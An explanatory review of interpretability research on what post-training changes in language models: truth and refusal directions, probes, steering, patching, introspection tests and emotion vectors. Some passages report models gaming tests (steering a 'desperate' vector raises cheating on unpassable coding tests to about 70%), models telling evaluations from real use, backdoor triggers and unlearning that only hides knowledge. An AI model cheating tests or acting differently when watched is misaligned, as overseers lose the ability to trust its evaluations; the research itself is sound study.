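# Latent capability or role-play? What prompts can reactivate in a language model after post-training

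## Directions, post-training and the four claims to keep apart

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text from books, websites and code. This produces a base model, which continues any text in whatever manner the text suggests. In a second phase, called post-training, developers train the model on a much smaller amount of selected material until it behaves as an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests.

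Post-training leaves much of the base model's internal machinery in place. With the right prompt, an assistant may show a skill it did not show before, speak in another character, or make statements about itself that it normally denies. There are two possible explanations. The prompt may have reactivated something the model learned in pretraining, in which case the behaviour is a sign of a latent capability. Or the prompt may have described a role, and the model produced text that fit it. Both can produce identical output, so researchers also look inside the model, where they can record and change every number.

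### From text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how the model processes them. A tokenizer turns "cat" into a number such as 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the Llama 2 model that Braun studied. The vector passes through that model's 32 layers, each of which changes it based on the surrounding text. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

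The usual way to picture the middle of this process comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h ← h + (output of the layer)

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector that enters at one layer stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them adds its opposite. Because all the layers share this stream, it makes sense to look for one direction across several of them, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out.

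Information passes between token positions through a mechanism called attention, which lets a position draw only on earlier positions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applies this to prompts that present a statement and then ask about it. The model computes its answer at the last position, and whatever it has worked out about the statement can reach that answer only through the positions after the statement, which are those of the question and the last position itself. A wrong answer can therefore arise because the model fails to represent the relevant fact, or because it represents the fact but goes wrong in the readout, the later computation that turns what the model represents into what it says.

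### The stages of post-training

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the three stages of a common post-training recipe. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, still by predicting the next token. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and learns to favour the chosen one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that pass a fixed check, such as whether the result of a sum is correct. In an older variant, a second model trained on people's preferences scores the answers.

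Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training, for a model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. These figures fit an influential view that Laubrock describes, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of a reply. If that is right, a prompt has a lot to reactivate. But training time alone doesn't establish the hypothesis, since a short phase of training can greatly change how a model behaves.

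The Olmo team also released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, from the end of each stage, so researchers can check at which stage a behaviour appears or disappears. But even the base checkpoint has been trained on some assistant-style text, because Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and written-out reasoning late in base training to prepare the model for post-training. An ability of the Olmo 3 base model predates SFT, but it may come from this data rather than from ordinary web pages and books.

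### Directions, and how to read and change them

To find a direction, researchers choose a layer and a token position, run the model on many texts that have some property and many that lack it, and record the vector h each time. Then they subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a truth direction this way in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They used simple statements about, for example, which country a city is in, and took h from the last token of the prompt.

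Reading a direction v means projecting a new vector h onto it, which gives the number (h · v) / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose a toy stream has only two dimensions, and true statements average (4, 2) and false ones (1, −2). Then v is (3, 4), with length 5. The average true statement projects to 4 and the average false one to −1. A new statement at (2, 1) projects to 2, slightly on the true side of the midpoint, 1.5. Braun rescales the line so that the two averages fall at −1 and +1, which puts the new statement at 0.2.

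The method assumes that a property varies along a line, which is true of only some properties. Braun separates a weak form of the assumption (some features are approximately linear directions) from a strong one (nearly all are) and judges the strong form almost certainly false. The subtraction also picks up every difference between the two sets of texts, so if the true statements happen to be longer, v points partly towards length. To avoid this, Laubrock used pairs of statements that differ in a single fact.

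A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the property from recorded activations. Du and colleagues use the direction itself as a probe by converting the product of h and v into a probability between 0 and 1. Other probes learn their own weights, which helps when the two groups of points overlap along v but separate along another direction. Researchers test both kinds on statements left out of the probe's training. A good score shows that a simple classifier can recover the property from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model's own later layers do so.

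Steering changes the stream while the model runs by replacing h with h + λv. λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes in the opposite direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which used an early version of the method, took v to be the difference between the activations for two prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. Braun averaged this difference over 250 pairs. Researchers can also delete a direction by subtracting from h its whole component along v. Steering shows what a push along v can do, but the effect varies from input to input, and large pushes degrade the generated text.

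Activation patching inserts a state that actually occurred in another run. Du and colleagues first record the model's states on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then run the false statement again, but replace the state at one layer and one token position with the corresponding state from the true run. If the answer moves from "false" towards "true", the inserted state carries something the answer depends on, though this may include more than the property of interest because they copy the whole state. Laubrock also patches between checkpoints, inserting a base model's states into its fine-tuned version to locate what post-training changed.

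### Four claims

These tools support different claims, and discussions of latent abilities often slide from one to another. An invented case helps to hold them apart.

Suppose an aquarium commissions a chatbot that talks like an old sea captain, and the developer uses post-training to make it play the character without any instruction. Researchers ask it to judge 100 true and 100 false statements about the sea. By default, the chatbot answers "true" to 60 of the true statements and 60 of the false ones, because the captain is written as a character who tells tall tales. A probe on the residual stream, meanwhile, classifies 95% of the statements correctly. When the researchers add a prompt telling the chatbot to answer as a marine biologist marking an exam, it answers "true" to 93 of the true statements and 6 of the false ones.

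- Encoding: the model's internal states carry the property. The probe supports this for truth.
- Use: the model's answers depend on what it encodes. By default they show no sign of it. Under the biologist prompt they probably do, but only an intervention such as patching can confirm it.
- Default: the model shows the behaviour without any special prompt. Here it doesn't.
- Elicitation: some prompt brings the behaviour out. Here one does.

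Most inferences from one claim to another fail. Encoding doesn't imply use, as the captain's default answers illustrate. Elicitation doesn't imply that the model had the ability beforehand. Pasting an encyclopedia article on the sea into the prompt would also improve the answers, but the model might just be copying from it. Good default behaviour doesn't imply use either. If the true statements in the test were all familiar phrases and the false ones all odd, a model could score well by judging familiarity alone. A model may also have an ability that no known prompt elicits, because nobody has tried every prompt.

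The biologist is a character too, just as the captain is. Role-play and latent capability are therefore not strict opposites. The prompt named a profession and supplied none of the 200 answers, so the sorting of true from false must have come from the model, whatever voice delivered it. Had the prompt asked for a wise mermaid who claims to feel the tides, the claim of feeling would have come straight from the description, and the same argument would give it no support. (Whether playing a character also changes the truth direction itself is a separate question, on which theories of role-play disagree.)

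### Three conditions for reactivation

Knowing that the biologist prompt works reveals little about how it works. Reactivation is one specific explanation, in which the prompt raises activity along a direction that survived post-training, and this increase causes the behaviour. For the chatbot, a natural candidate is a direction that separates sober reports from tall tales, which the base model would have formed from training text full of both. For this explanation to be correct, three things must be true.

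1. The direction is the same before and after post-training.
2. The prompt raises activity along it.
3. Cancelling that rise removes the behaviour.

To check whether the direction is the same in the base and post-trained checkpoints, researchers compute v separately in each and take the cosine of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A high cosine is not enough, because the later layers might have stopped responding to the direction. So Du and colleagues also took their truth direction from the base model and used it to probe and steer the post-trained model. If the two directions are unrelated, the prompt may still activate something real, but post-training built or rebuilt it.

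The rise is the difference between projections on the same statements with and without the prompt. For example, the sober-report projection might average 0.4 by default and 2.1 under the biologist prompt. A second prompt of similar length and topic, under which the model still answers as the captain, should produce no such rise. Even then, the projection could go up only because the biologist prompt contains sober words, such as mentions of exams and biologists, and the model represents the words it has just processed. In that case, the rise would have no bearing on the answers.

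To test whether the prompt's effect depends on the rise, the researchers leave the prompt in place and subtract 1.7 units along v while the model runs, which returns the projection to its default value. If the tall tales return, the rise was necessary for the prompt's effect. If the sober answers continue, the rise merely accompanied them and the prompt works by another route. A result in between is also quite possible, since the direction might account for half the effect. Subtracting only the rise is better than deleting the direction, because deletion might also damage processing that the default behaviour needs. Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so the researchers also need to check that subtracting the same amount along random directions leaves the sober answers unchanged. Laubrock used this kind of control for steering, with 100 comparison directions.

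There is some reason to expect prompts to work this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats examples in a prompt and steering vectors as two ways of shifting the odds that a model assigns to a concept, such as a persona, and holds that the two shifts add up on a logarithmic scale. When fitted to the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this account predicted held-out answer probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The fit is close, but it is only to outputs, and two interventions can change the probability of "yes" by the same amount through different internal mechanisms. The result therefore makes reactivation more plausible without meeting the three conditions.

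### Hits, false alarms and bias

All of this assumes that the behaviour is a real ability, which a count of successes can't show. The captain answered "true" to 60% of the true statements but also to 60% of the false ones, so the answers didn't distinguish between them.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, deals with this by keeping two rates. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers when the property is present. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of "yes" answers when it is absent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

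d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the answers separate real cases from false ones. The criterion, c, measures bias and is positive when the model leans towards "no" and negative when it leans towards "yes".

The last two rows of the table come from real experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Researchers added a concept's vector to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, a Google model, in some trials but not in others. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

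| Case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: says yes 40% of the time in every case | 40% | 40% | 0 | +0.25 |
| Invented: cautious | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | +1.15 |
| Invented: eager | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.15 |
| Gemma3-27B, base | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | about 0 | about +0.2 |
| Gemma3-27B, post-trained | 10.8% | 0% | above 0 | strongly positive |

Going by hits alone, the base model detects four times as many injections as its post-trained successor, and one might conclude that post-training suppressed an ability. The false alarms turn this round. The base model says yes about 40% of the time whether or not anything is there, so it detects nothing. The post-trained model rarely says yes, but when it does, there was an injection. (Its d′ has no exact value, because z of 0% is minus infinity. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, d′ would be about 1.1.)

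A hit rate of 40% can also reflect real detection. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which by default denies any injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A prompt that merely made the model more willing to say yes would have raised both rates together.

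Accuracy does not distinguish the cautious model in the table from the eager one. With equal numbers of real and false cases, both are right 69% of the time. Dong and colleagues found such a pair on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples. They also steered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model towards acting. Its rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55% and its criterion fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by about three points, so counting only the calls would have wrongly suggested a hidden ability to use tools.

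Sensitivity can also be negative. A captain who called 95% of the true statements false and 95% of the false ones true would be right only 5% of the time, with a d′ of −3.3. Bias cannot produce that pattern, because it shifts the answers to true and false statements in the same direction. To be wrong so reliably, the model has to distinguish true statements from false ones and then give the opposite answer. Laubrock found milder cases of this in several real models that had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

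## Which directions survive post-training

A prompt can reactivate a direction only if post-training left that direction in place. In comparisons of base and post-trained checkpoints, the truth direction is almost unchanged, while how much the refusal direction changes depends on the kind of post-training the model received. In other cases, the direction stays the same, but post-training changes how active it usually is or how it affects the answer.

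### Measuring survival

Comparing vectors from the two models makes sense here only because one was trained from the other. The coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary, so two models trained from separate random initializations could represent truth along unrelated directions. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the post-trained model keeps the base model's coordinates.

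The easiest measure to compute is the cosine between the direction in the base model and the direction in the post-trained one. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even 0.3 is far from chance. High values are easier to misread, because even a cosine of 0.72 leaves an angle of 44 degrees between the directions. Estimating each direction from a limited number of texts also adds noise, which lowers the cosine. A fair ceiling is the cosine between two directions from the same model, each computed from half of the texts.

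In a probe transfer test, researchers fit a probe to the base model's activations and use it to classify the post-trained model's activations. They compare its accuracy with that of a native probe, which they fit to the post-trained model itself. In a steering transfer test, they add the base model's vector to the post-trained model's residual stream and compare the effect with that of the native vector. Cosine similarities and probes only test what a model represents, while steering also tests whether the later layers still respond to it.

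### Truth

Du and colleagues made all three comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They compared the base model with two post-trained versions. One was Meta's Instruct model, which went through every stage of post-training. The other was a model that the Tülu project trained from the same base using only SFT.

They used six sets of short statements, such as "The otter is a mammal" and "Titanium has the symbol B". For each test set, they computed the direction from the other five, so that a probe could not succeed by learning which cities go with which countries. The directions from the three models had high cosine similarity, and the probes transferred well. The table gives the percentage of statements that each probe classified correctly.

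| Test statements | Base model, own probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
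| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the SFT model, the base probe outperforms the native one on five of the six sets. On the Instruct model, it does better on three and worse on three. Its largest lead is 3.8 points and its largest deficit is 2.3. On the cities set, the base probe classifies 81% of the statements correctly in the base model and 96% in the Instruct model. Post-training kept the direction but changed where the statements fall along it. It may have spread the true and false statements further apart, or it may have shifted both groups so that the probe's dividing point separates them better.

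For steering, Du and colleagues measured how far a vector flips the model's answers. Let P be the average probability of "true" minus the average probability of "false", so that P runs from −1 to 1. For false statements,

effect = (P after steering − P before) / (1 − P before)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels every false statement true with full confidence. If steering raises P from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44 / 1.8 = 0.8. True statements use the mirror image of the formula.

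| Test statements | Base model, own vector | SFT model, own vector | SFT model, base vector | Instruct model, own vector | Instruct model, base vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
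| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base vector outperforms the native one in 11 of 12 comparisons. The margins are small, and I would not conclude much from them. Each vector was added at its own length, so a slightly longer base vector could account for the difference. In one example, the Instruct model rejects "The city of Paris is in China" with near certainty, but gives "true" a probability of 0.94 when either vector is added.

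The base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B gave similar results. The base probe was never more than 0.2 points worse than the native one, and the steering effects differed by at most 0.02. (Du and colleagues dropped a Mistral SFT model from this test because its probe results were no better than guessing.) The first condition for reactivation therefore holds for the truth direction in two model families, at least for short statements of plain fact.

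### Knowledge that transfers in one direction

To judge whether Paris is in France, a model also has to retrieve something about Paris. Du and colleagues looked for where this happens by patching states from true statements into false ones at every layer and token within each model. The resulting maps show that the subject, the object and the last token matter. The maps of the base and post-trained Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of statements. This also held for facts extracted from the SFT data, so the stability isn't limited to facts that were absent from post-training.

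Similar maps show that the models store knowledge in the same places, but its form could still differ, so the researchers also patched states from each model into the other. States from the base model nearly always changed the post-trained model's answer much as its own states did, but patching in the other direction often failed.

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and develops new ones beside them. Similarly, a new version of a word processor can open old files, but the old version can't open new ones because the format has been extended. Reactivation only requires the old representations to remain usable, since a prompt to a post-trained model can use any of them that the model's later layers still respond to. But patching copies a whole state, so the test can't show which part of a post-trained state the base model fails to use. That part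 could be knowledge or something about the format of the reply.

### Refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction in each model from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. By contrast with the earlier directions, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both post-trained models. They added these directions to the residual stream while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and counted the replies that opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't". Without steering, almost none did.

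| Model that receives the vector | Its own vector | SFT model's vector | Base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.59 | not reported | 0.59 |
| SFT | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The base vector makes the base model refuse more than half of these requests, but it has almost no effect on the Instruct model. The native vector makes the Instruct model refuse every time. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the old one has limited use afterwards. They found the same in small Qwen and Gemma models.

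In the SFT model, however, the base vector produces refusals 85% of the time, even though its cosine with that model's own refusal direction is also low. So a low cosine does not prove that a direction has stopped working. A model can have several directions that trigger the same behaviour, and comparing two groups of texts finds only one of them. The SFT vector also works almost perfectly in the Instruct model, so Meta and the Tülu project apparently arrived at compatible versions of refusal through separate post-training.

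Truth and refusal may differ partly because of what the base model had to learn. Predicting ordinary text rewards a model for separating true statements from false ones, but gives it much less practice at refusing requests as an assistant. A base model that seldom refuses probably distinguishes harmful from harmless requests mostly by topic.

Du and colleagues also studied confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its chosen token. Post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with their base versions. The cause must be something other than the "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which were an obvious candidate because they flatten or sharpen the probabilities without changing which token is most likely. The researchers identified ten such neurons in each model and found largely the same ones, with similar properties, before and after post-training.

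### The same direction with a different effect

A high cosine between a direction before and after post-training does not prove that it still has the same effect on the model's answers, because the later layers may use it differently. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has a truth direction v = (0.6, 0.8), and the score for answering "true" is h · w, where h is the stream's activation and w stands for everything the later layers do. If w is also (0.6, 0.8), each unit along v raises the score by 1. If post-training then changes w to (0.8, −0.6) and leaves v alone, v · w becomes 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a push along v no longer affects the answer. The cosine between the old and new truth directions is still 1, and a probe works as well as before.

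Real changes are less clean, but a study of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, comes close. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tracked this distinction through the published checkpoints of Olmo 3: the base model, SFT, DPO and Think, the final version, which writes out its reasoning. At each checkpoint they computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but the wording of one suggested a real user and the wording of the other suggested a test. They then checked whether the direction separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

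The base models already made the distinction at some layers. SFT sharpened it, and later stages changed it little. The cosine between the base direction and the later ones was 0.72 (an angle of 44 degrees) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (34 degrees) in the 32-billion one. Among the SFT, DPO and Think directions, it was at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees).

Heidari and colleagues also steered each checkpoint and had GPT-5.4 score the replies from 0 to 3 for signs that the model was treating the prompt as a test. In the smaller Olmo model, the largest effect grew from stage to stage and reached about 0.7 points at the Think checkpoint. In the larger model, the effect was largest at the base checkpoint, shrank after SFT, stayed about the same through DPO and grew again at Think, but only to about 0.2 points. The paper's abstract describes steady growth, which fits only the smaller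 model. In both models, though, the effect of steering changed between checkpoints whose directions were almost identical.

Unprompted remarks about being tested also became more common. At the larger model size, 0.9% of the base model's replies contained any sign of such a remark, compared with 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% for Think. The last rise may be because the Think model writes out its reasoning, which leaves more room for such remarks.

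Heidari and colleagues used a separate direction for each checkpoint and did not test the base model's direction on later ones, so their results don't show how much a 44-degree turn matters. In the refusal experiment, vectors with very low cosines worked well in one model and hardly at all in another, so the angle alone isn't enough to predict how well a vector will work.

### Emotion vectors and a new resting level

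Post-training can also keep a direction but change how active it usually is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe a likely case in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who feel that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the patterns that dominated in emotionally neutral text, to exclude features unrelated to emotion.

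The resulting vectors affect behaviour. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests it could not pass without cheating. As the researchers moved from steering against the "desperate" vector to steering towards it, the share of attempts in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%.

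Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors to compare the base and post-trained models on neutral and emotionally difficult questions. They measured activity at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. The two models had similar profiles of active emotions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on difficult ones. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active after post-training, while "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less active. The shifts on the two kinds of question were closely correlated, at 0.90.

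Post-training also changed the model's replies. When a user called it the wisest AI they had ever met, the base version replied that it was flattered. The post-trained version replied that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable", and its activity along the "jubilant" and "ecstatic" directions was lower than in the base version.

If post-training shifts activity by roughly the same amount whatever the question, the default level changes, but a prompt can still push activity up or down from there. Reactivation is most plausible in this case, because a prompt would only have to reverse that shift.

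The researchers assumed, without measuring, that the emotion directions had stayed the same after post-training. If a direction had turned by 44 degrees, as in the smaller Olmo model, measuring along the old vector would capture only 72% of the activity along the new one, so an emotion could look weaker when it was not. This effect cannot explain every change, since "brooding" activity was strong on a question about the model's retirement, where the base model had shown much less. Computing the emotion vectors separately in each model and taking the cosine between them would test the assumption more directly. The causal experiments also used only the post-trained model, so they don't show whether the same vectors drive the base model's behaviour.

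### Bypassed circuits and reused neurons

An early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), traced how training can change a model's behaviour without removing the underlying capability. The study used DPO to train GPT2-medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to produce less toxic text.

Their explanation depends on how a neuron works. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors, a key k and a value v. The neuron multiplies the stream by its key, passes the result through a function σ that lets positive numbers through and nearly blocks negative ones, and adds its value in that amount:

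h ← h + σ(h · k) v

The key determines when the neuron fires, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about half a million labelled comments and looked for values that pointed the same way as the probe. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one such value from the stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.31, while DPO lowered it to 0.21.

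DPO barely changed the keys and values of these neurons (cosines above 0.99), but the neurons fired less. Many tiny changes across the layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the region where the keys respond. Suppose a key is (1, 0) and the stream is at (2, 1). The neuron receives 2 and fires. An offset of (−2.5, 0) moves the stream to (−0.5, 1), so the neuron receives −0.5 and barely fires, even though its weights have not changed. When Lee and colleagues altered the model so that the neurons fired again, the toxic text returned. The values had kept their function, but the experiment did not show that a prompt could cause the same change.

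The study covered one small model, one behaviour and a single round of preference training, so it was unclear at the time how far its findings would carry over to a modern assistant. Newer work supports its central idea in larger models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a reason to treat a neuron's value as a unit with a stable meaning. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the same name, "John", in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the software John the Ripper.

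*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base versions. As test cases, researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models an unusual behaviour, such as a response to a secret trigger. The comparison indicates that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Lee and colleagues also found that training changed the use of existing neurons, but in GPT-2 it silenced them instead of using them for a new behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it.

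*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also supports the idea of an offset. It compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference between their activations appears even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding it to the residual stream produces text that resembles the fine-tuning data. So the training shifted activations even on inputs unrelated to its subject, much like the constant shift in Claude's emotion vectors. Narrow fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for full post-training, though, because a broad mixture of training data is less likely to produce a single constant shift.

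### Where post-training adds something new

Looking up one direction at a time can only answer questions that a researcher thought to ask. A method called model diffing searches more widely for differences between two models, often with a tool called a crosscoder. A crosscoder takes the states of both models on the same text and learns to rebuild them from a shared list of features, of which only a few are active at once:

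h_base ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

h_post ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Here f₁ is the current strength of the first feature, and a₁ and b₁ are its directions in the base model and the post-trained model. If a₁ and b₁ are similar, both models represent the feature in the same way. If a₁ is close to zero and b₁ is not, the feature appears to be new. However, the crosscoder is an approximation, so a feature can look new because the crosscoder failed to reconstruct the base model's version of it.

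In Laubrock's review of such comparisons, much of what chat training adds seems to sit at the tokens of the chat template, the markers that open and close each turn. These markers lie between the user's text and the reply, so what the model computes there can shape the whole answer without changing how it represents that text. A direction may therefore look unchanged when researchers measure it at the words of a statement but quite different when they measure it at the marker that follows.

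These findings bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, the proposal by Zhou and colleagues in 2023 that post-training mainly teaches format and style. Some of the early support came from showing that a prompt with a few well-chosen examples or a suitable instruction can make a base model behave much like a post-trained assistant. Such results are harder to interpret with recent base models like Olmo 3, which have already been trained on instruction data.

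A modest version of the hypothesis is well supported. The truth direction, the places where models store facts and the functions of many neurons seem to come mainly from pretraining. In Laubrock's own experiments, post-training also mostly preserved how a model represents a text, even when the model's answers did not use the represented information.

The word "superficial" fits less well. Post-training largely rebuilt the refusal direction in Llama's Instruct model and added representations of knowledge that the base model could not use. It also changes more than the last steps before the answer. When Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, the weights responsible for a change in the answers were in the early layers for one task and in the middle layers for another. The change made the model's judgments considerably better or worse, depending on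 the task.

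## When a model represents something its answers do not use

A direction can survive post-training without the readout using it. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgment. Post-training made the models worse on average at one kind, and greatly improved the other in models that had been bad at it. For both kinds, probes could recover the correct answer with good accuracy before and after post-training.

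### Judging who wrote a text

In the first test, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The correct answer is known, and the model receives the whole text, so it doesn't need to recall any facts. Laubrock used 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

The probes used the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the network. To compare probes with answers, Laubrock calculated sensitivity from graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers:

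d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 50% gives a d′ of 0, and 76% gives about 1. The median probe reached a d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries, so it scored the AI text higher in 83%, 97% and more than 99% of pairs, respectively.

The score for the models' own answers was the log-probability of "AI" as the next word minus that of "human". The table gives the resulting d′ before and after post-training, using the same plain prompt in both cases.

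| Model | Chats, base | Chats, post-trained | News, base | News, post-trained | Summaries, base | Summaries, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 | −0.72 | +0.48 | −0.34 | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 | −0.81 | −0.02 | +0.07 | +1.64 | +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 | −0.80 | −0.36 | −1.01 | +0.55 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | +0.28 | −0.14 | −0.45 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
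| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 | −0.70 | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.43 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.60 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The answers are far less sensitive than the probes, and many of their sensitivity values are negative. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B gave the AI text the higher score in only 28% of chat pairs, which a general lean towards "human" can't explain. Sensitivity fell after post-training in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. A model that started at chance would go from giving the AI text the higher score in 50% of pairs to doing so in about 40%.

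The average is more reliable than any single entry. It was −0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three wordings. The result is also more about how strongly the model prefers a word than about its final answer, because in 23 of the table's 36 entries the model preferred the same word for over 95% of the texts.

The information the models failed to use was mostly superficial. A classifier that only counted words did about as well as the probes or better. The useful cues differed between collections, and a probe trained on the newspaper segments sorted the chats the wrong way round in the Gemma and Qwen models. A fixed idea of what AI text looks like could therefore help on one collection and hurt on another. In the chats, several post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages contained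 more of both.

### Statements with "not"

The second test used 748 pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes trained on these statements reached the maximum d′ of 4.54 in every base model and at least 4.31 after post-training, but the models' answers varied much more.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
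| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Post-training repaired the answers of the first four models, although the values for the two Gemma base models are less certain because those models put only about a quarter of their probability or less on "True" and "False". Post-training changed the answers much less on affirmative statements about a wide range of facts. Most base models' answers to these statements were already close to the probes (1.79 against 2.15 in OLMo 2), so the models had little unused information.

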